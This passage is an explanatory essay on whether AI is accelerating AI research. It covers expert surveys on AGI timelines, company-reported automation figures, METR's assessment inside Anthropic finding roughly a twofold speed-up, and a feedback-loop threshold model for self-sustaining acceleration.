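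They also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the occupation question also requiring businesses to deploy the machines, but both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". A difference of 69 years between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that many respondents did not have a settled date in mind.

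Another AI Impacts question is closer to a singularity forecast. Researchers in the 2016 survey had to suppose that AI systems do nearly all research and development, then judge how likely it was that the resulting feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 29 per cent thought this likely or quite likely, 21 per cent gave it about an even chance, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The question has a condition, a rough measure and a time limit, so it is more testable than most. The answers date from before large language models.

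In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, asked a panel of experts whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave such agreement an 80 per cent chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, and a separate group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, put it at 2047. The 2050 figure leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this century, so the experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050, rather than 50.

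These dates are decades later than the AI Futures Project's, partly because the definition is demanding. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a reason to give the experts' later dates less weight, although underestimating progress on benchmarks does not prove that their dates for AGI are too late.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits such as scarce computing power.

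The wording here is also open to misunderstanding. The main definition given to participants described AI that develops more advanced AI, "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. But if every round is faster and better than the last, growth is faster than exponential. A version in the interview guide instead described explosive growth "beyond our comprehension". A researcher who expects steady exponential progress could accept the first description and reject the second.

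In the interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have seen more of the latest systems, but they work for firms that need to impress investors, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such firms. Academics told the interviewers that their colleagues reward scepticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part, ten of them recruited through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the reasons each side gives than of how many researchers hold each view.

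Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change the participants' minds. One company researcher suggested watching for AI that can complete 40-hour tasks. He thought this might take five more doublings in task length, at about four months each, which would put it around spring 2027. A doctoral student wanted to see an AI propose a new training method and show that it works on a large model. A nonprofit researcher suggested an AI that trains a small language model entirely by itself, even if unreliably.

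People who expect gradual change rather than an explosion could accept all three milestones. The nonprofit researcher also suggested directly measuring how much AI speeds up the work of researchers at the leading companies, and whether that speed-up keeps growing. This comes closer to distinguishing the two views.

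## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Outsiders can rarely measure how much AI speeds up research at the leading companies, or whether the speed-up keeps growing. The companies more often publish the share of their work that AI does. A high share does not prove that progress is faster, and faster progress does not prove that an intelligence explosion has begun, though readers tend to draw both conclusions.

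Suppose programming takes up 40 per cent of a laboratory's research time, and an AI system takes over all of it and works ten times as fast as the staff did. The other 60 per cent of the work takes as long as before, so a project that used to take 100 days now takes 64, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. If the staff then need 36 days to check the code, the project takes 100 days again, even though AI writes all the code.

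A doubling in the pace of AI progress may be a one-time increase or the start of self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose a laboratory's models gain 15 points a year on some index of capability, and AI tools raise that to 30. If the tools give no further help, the models will keep gaining 30 points a year. If better models double the pace again each year, the yearly gains will be 30, 60 and 120 points. The two cases are identical after one year, but after three years the total gains are 90 points in the first and 210 in the second. Even the second case would count as self-sustaining acceleration only if the laboratory could keep it up without continually adding chips and staff.

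### How much of the work AI does

The best-known figures on AI's share of the work come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its software in May. Tom's Hardware highlights two more results from the essay. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic reported all these figures itself, without an audit, days after filing to go public.

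Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that even allowing for this, the figure implies a large gain. Assuming that each line is as good as before and no wordier, he concluded from standard economic models that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. If research output rose with the square root of the amount of code, for instance, eight times the code would mean about 2.8 times the output. Others at METR disagree. His assumption about quality is the weak point, because people who can produce code with little effort have less reason to keep it short or to leave out what hardly matters.

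In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26 per cent was. The index measures Claude's share of the work, so it doesn't directly show how much faster the research goes. If the 26 per cent took no time and nothing else changed, Anthropic would work only about 1.35 times as fast.

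OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Agents that need that much help can still save researchers time, but the announcement does not show how much.

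Companies rarely let outsiders check such claims on real research, so the small trial in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) is useful. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and did all the engineering. The researchers behind that work then read the two results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. The trial covered only two cases, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the result fits the idea that AI will learn to carry out research before it can judge it well. It is not evidence against a speed-up, because an agent that does all the engineering saves a great deal of time even if people have to choose the questions and discard the bad answers.

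### What staff believe

Asking researchers how much AI helps them seems the simplest way to measure a speed-up. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, whose median estimates of how much more valuable AI had made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Their median estimate for speed was 3 times, but METR expects speed to overstate value because people also get faster at things that matter little. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with METR's randomised trial, in which the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. The two studies did not cover the same people, but the conflict is a reason to doubt self-reports.

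Anthropic's staff give higher figures. In April 2026 they estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if this were literally true, Anthropic would be equally well off giving up its AI systems and having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The author considered so large an effect very unlikely.

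By October, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model put the factor at about 12 on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The numbers came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated them as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company. For example, ten people who each finish their code in an hour instead of a day may all have to wait for the same training run.

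METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey in May. It objected to the small sample and coarse questions, and said Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could replace the researchers. Agreement among staff that no model could do their job is therefore only weak evidence against a large speed-up.

### Trends in public models

Besides asking researchers, one can check whether the AI systems they produce are improving faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several simple curves, such as a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of four measures of capability and compared how well the curves predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, AI systems that work through a problem at length before answering.

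The best available score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. According to Epoch's September 2026 figures, it has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. It went from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Growth seems to have sped up once, in 2024, and then stayed roughly constant. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the speedup, and growth was barely faster in 2026, when AI companies were using agents heavily.

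METR's time horizon might have settled whether 2026 was different, but models have exceeded the range it can measure reliably. The horizon at a 50 per cent success rate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In January METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months over the whole series since 2019, though later estimates are nearer four months. Mythos Preview then scored "at least 16 hours", and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the series cannot show whether growth sped up after that point.

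### METR inside Anthropic

The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. At Anthropic's invitation, METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

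The main published result uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was similar. Most of its staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

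METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on ever more computing power. Other forecasters had also expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI risk, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year across the industry and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. On those figures, compute accounts for somewhat more than half of ordinary progress. If compute's contribution stayed the same while total progress became 1.9 times as fast, algorithms would have had to improve about three times as fast as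 before. This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic's figures may differ from the industry's.

METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. This estimate is tentative because nobody could run a second Anthropic without AI for comparison. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It based its judgement partly on the interviews, in which staff described AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw some signs that AI systems would soon contribute more on their own.

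METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would stop further progress within the next 12 months. If that is right, the shortage of experiments that worried Whitfill and Wu is not yet limiting progress at Anthropic. However, METR changed its mind several times as it got more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its present view.

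Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of several bottlenecks. METR could freely state its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on the removed material. Much of that material had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

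### Why the estimates differ

Three months earlier, Anthropic's public risk report had stated that AI was speeding up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had lowered its confidence in this statement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the risk report, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times, and that the company thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's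 early-warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic's estimates then rose with each publication. The system card (the technical document released with a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7. METR's estimate was 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. So the change from "not yet by a factor of 2" in August to "around twice" in November is much smaller than it looks.

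The estimates also use different baselines. Anthropic's August statement compared the pace of its research with what the pace would be without AI, while the index compares present progress with past progress. If Anthropic would by now have slowed to three-quarters of its old pace without AI, a twofold speed-up from AI would appear in the index as 1.5.

| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
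| Anthropic, August, public | Research with AI and without it | Not yet 2 |
| Anthropic, August, private | Research with AI and without it | Just below 2 |
| Haiku 5.5 card | Index growth now and earlier, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR, November | The same, with the newest internal models | 1.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models added | Index growth now and earlier | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, September | Best public model of any company, before and after mid-2025 | Little change |

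The figure of 1.4 comes from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), which also reports that METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. A result at the low end of that range would leave little to explain.

A doubling at Anthropic could be consistent with Epoch's steady line if Anthropic was catching up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made this argument after METR's report came out, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread opened in 2024. On this account, the 2024 speedup in the public trend came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models and pulled ahead. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled too, but only in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, without a second speedup in the industry's best score. Anthropic may therefore only have adopted the same large-scale training for reasoning a year later, with coding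 agents contributing little to its speedup.

This explanation fits the public data well and agrees with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's attribution of most of the present acceleration to AI, but that attribution depends on evidence that is not public. The two explanations predict different trends in Anthropic's scores. If a new training method raised the pace once, the scores should keep rising along the new line. If AI is now driving the improvement, and each better model helps more than the last, the line should steepen again, even if computing power grows no faster than before.

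The line itself depends partly on one model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the points also fit a sudden jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as steep as before. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Mythos Preview seems to belong to a new and larger class of model, so the jump may have occurred because Anthropic used an unusual amount of computing power on it. Progress would then slow again once compute use returned to trend. METR's confidence about training compute counts against this explanation, as far as outsiders can judge it. The same article suggests that Anthropic may tune its models towards its internal benchmarks, which would raise AECI more than Epoch's index.

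METR says the study may overstate the acceleration, because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, making present growth look faster by comparison, and because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. METR says the study may also understate it, because some growth rates had risen further just before the study ended and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

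### Whether the loop is strong enough

Even an exact figure for the speed-up would not show whether the acceleration sustains itself. For that, one needs to know how much each improvement in AI adds to the next. Cunningham and colleagues estimated this in September 2026 by multiplying the elasticities of the three links in the feedback loop. The acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

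One estimate of the return to research divides the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. At that ratio, if algorithms improve by 15 per cent, research effort also has to rise by about 15 per cent to keep the pace of improvement from falling, because the next improvements are harder to find.

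The estimate of how algorithms affect capability comes from plotting models' ECI scores against the logarithm of their training compute, which gives a slope of about 6.5. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, raising a model's score by one ECI point requires algorithms that are roughly 15 per cent more efficient.

On these values, gaining one point requires algorithms to improve by about 15 per cent, which makes further progress about 15 per cent harder. If a model that scores one point higher raises research productivity by more than that, progress speeds up even without more people or chips. A smaller gain slows progress unless people or chips make up the difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have needed that upgrade to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent to keep progress from slowing without more people or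 chips.

Nobody has measured the gain per point directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it roughly from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. The threshold is 15 per cent a point, which would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent a point.

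The average gain of 9 per cent per point is below the threshold of 15, but an average over 16 points hides any change along the way. If the first eight points made researchers only 1.3 times as productive, and the last eight raised that to four times, then each of the last eight was worth about 15 per cent, enough to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

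The threshold also depends on its inputs. They took the tripling of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study of pretraining, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of training. If only that input changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. If research effort has instead been growing tenfold a year while algorithmic efficiency tripled, the threshold rises to over 30 per cent. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute that it devotes to coding agents makes faster growth in research effort plausible. The finding that the loop is still too weak is therefore a best guess, and revising one input could reverse it.

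The missing number can also be estimated from spending. Older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much as having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. The effect on total research is proportional to the share of the research budget spent on running those AI researchers. If the figure is 30 per cent, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on AI labour to reach the threshold, and if it is 15 per cent, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. No company publishes this share, but if it is still a few per cent, the loop is almost certainly too weak.

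### Fast where answers are easy to check

A feedback loop in AI research can sustain itself while having little effect on most of the world. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help AI systems find better algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful across the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into research. Algorithmic progress could therefore accelerate while broad capabilities lag, particularly if broad capabilities need data that AI systems cannot generate.

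Broad abilities may not accelerate too if algorithmic improvements help them less over time. Suppose the narrow loop has a total elasticity of 1.2, above the threshold of 1. If each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms weakens their effect on broad abilities by 0.3 per cent, the total for broad abilities is 0.9, below the threshold. AI would then get better and better at improving AI, while its usefulness elsewhere grew at a falling rate.

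METR's finding of a doubled pace concerns well-specified tasks, so it mostly reflects narrow capabilities. Naam found a gap between benchmark trends and the real work of staff at OpenAI and Google, which suggests that broad capabilities are lagging. He used little data from Anthropic because the company had not released any in comparable detail. His figures do not contradict METR's, since they come from other companies and a different kind of task. Together, the two sets of figures are roughly what one would expect if narrow capabilities were pulling ahead.

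Revenue is a rough measure of broad usefulness, since customers pay for what helps them. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth sped up. Any trend that combines several companies, whether in revenue or capability, can appear to accelerate for the same reason.

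### Figures that would help

Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to disclose how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their laboratories, how they divide research budgets among people, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Disclosing these numbers would give away few secrets, and anyone could then recalculate the threshold each year and see whether the gain per ECI point was approaching it.

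Anthropic may supply some of these measurements. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks, with the company's own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Anthropic's analysis would be most informative if it treated the months before and after October 2025 separately, because a single figure for the whole year would not show whether the pace doubled once or is still rising.
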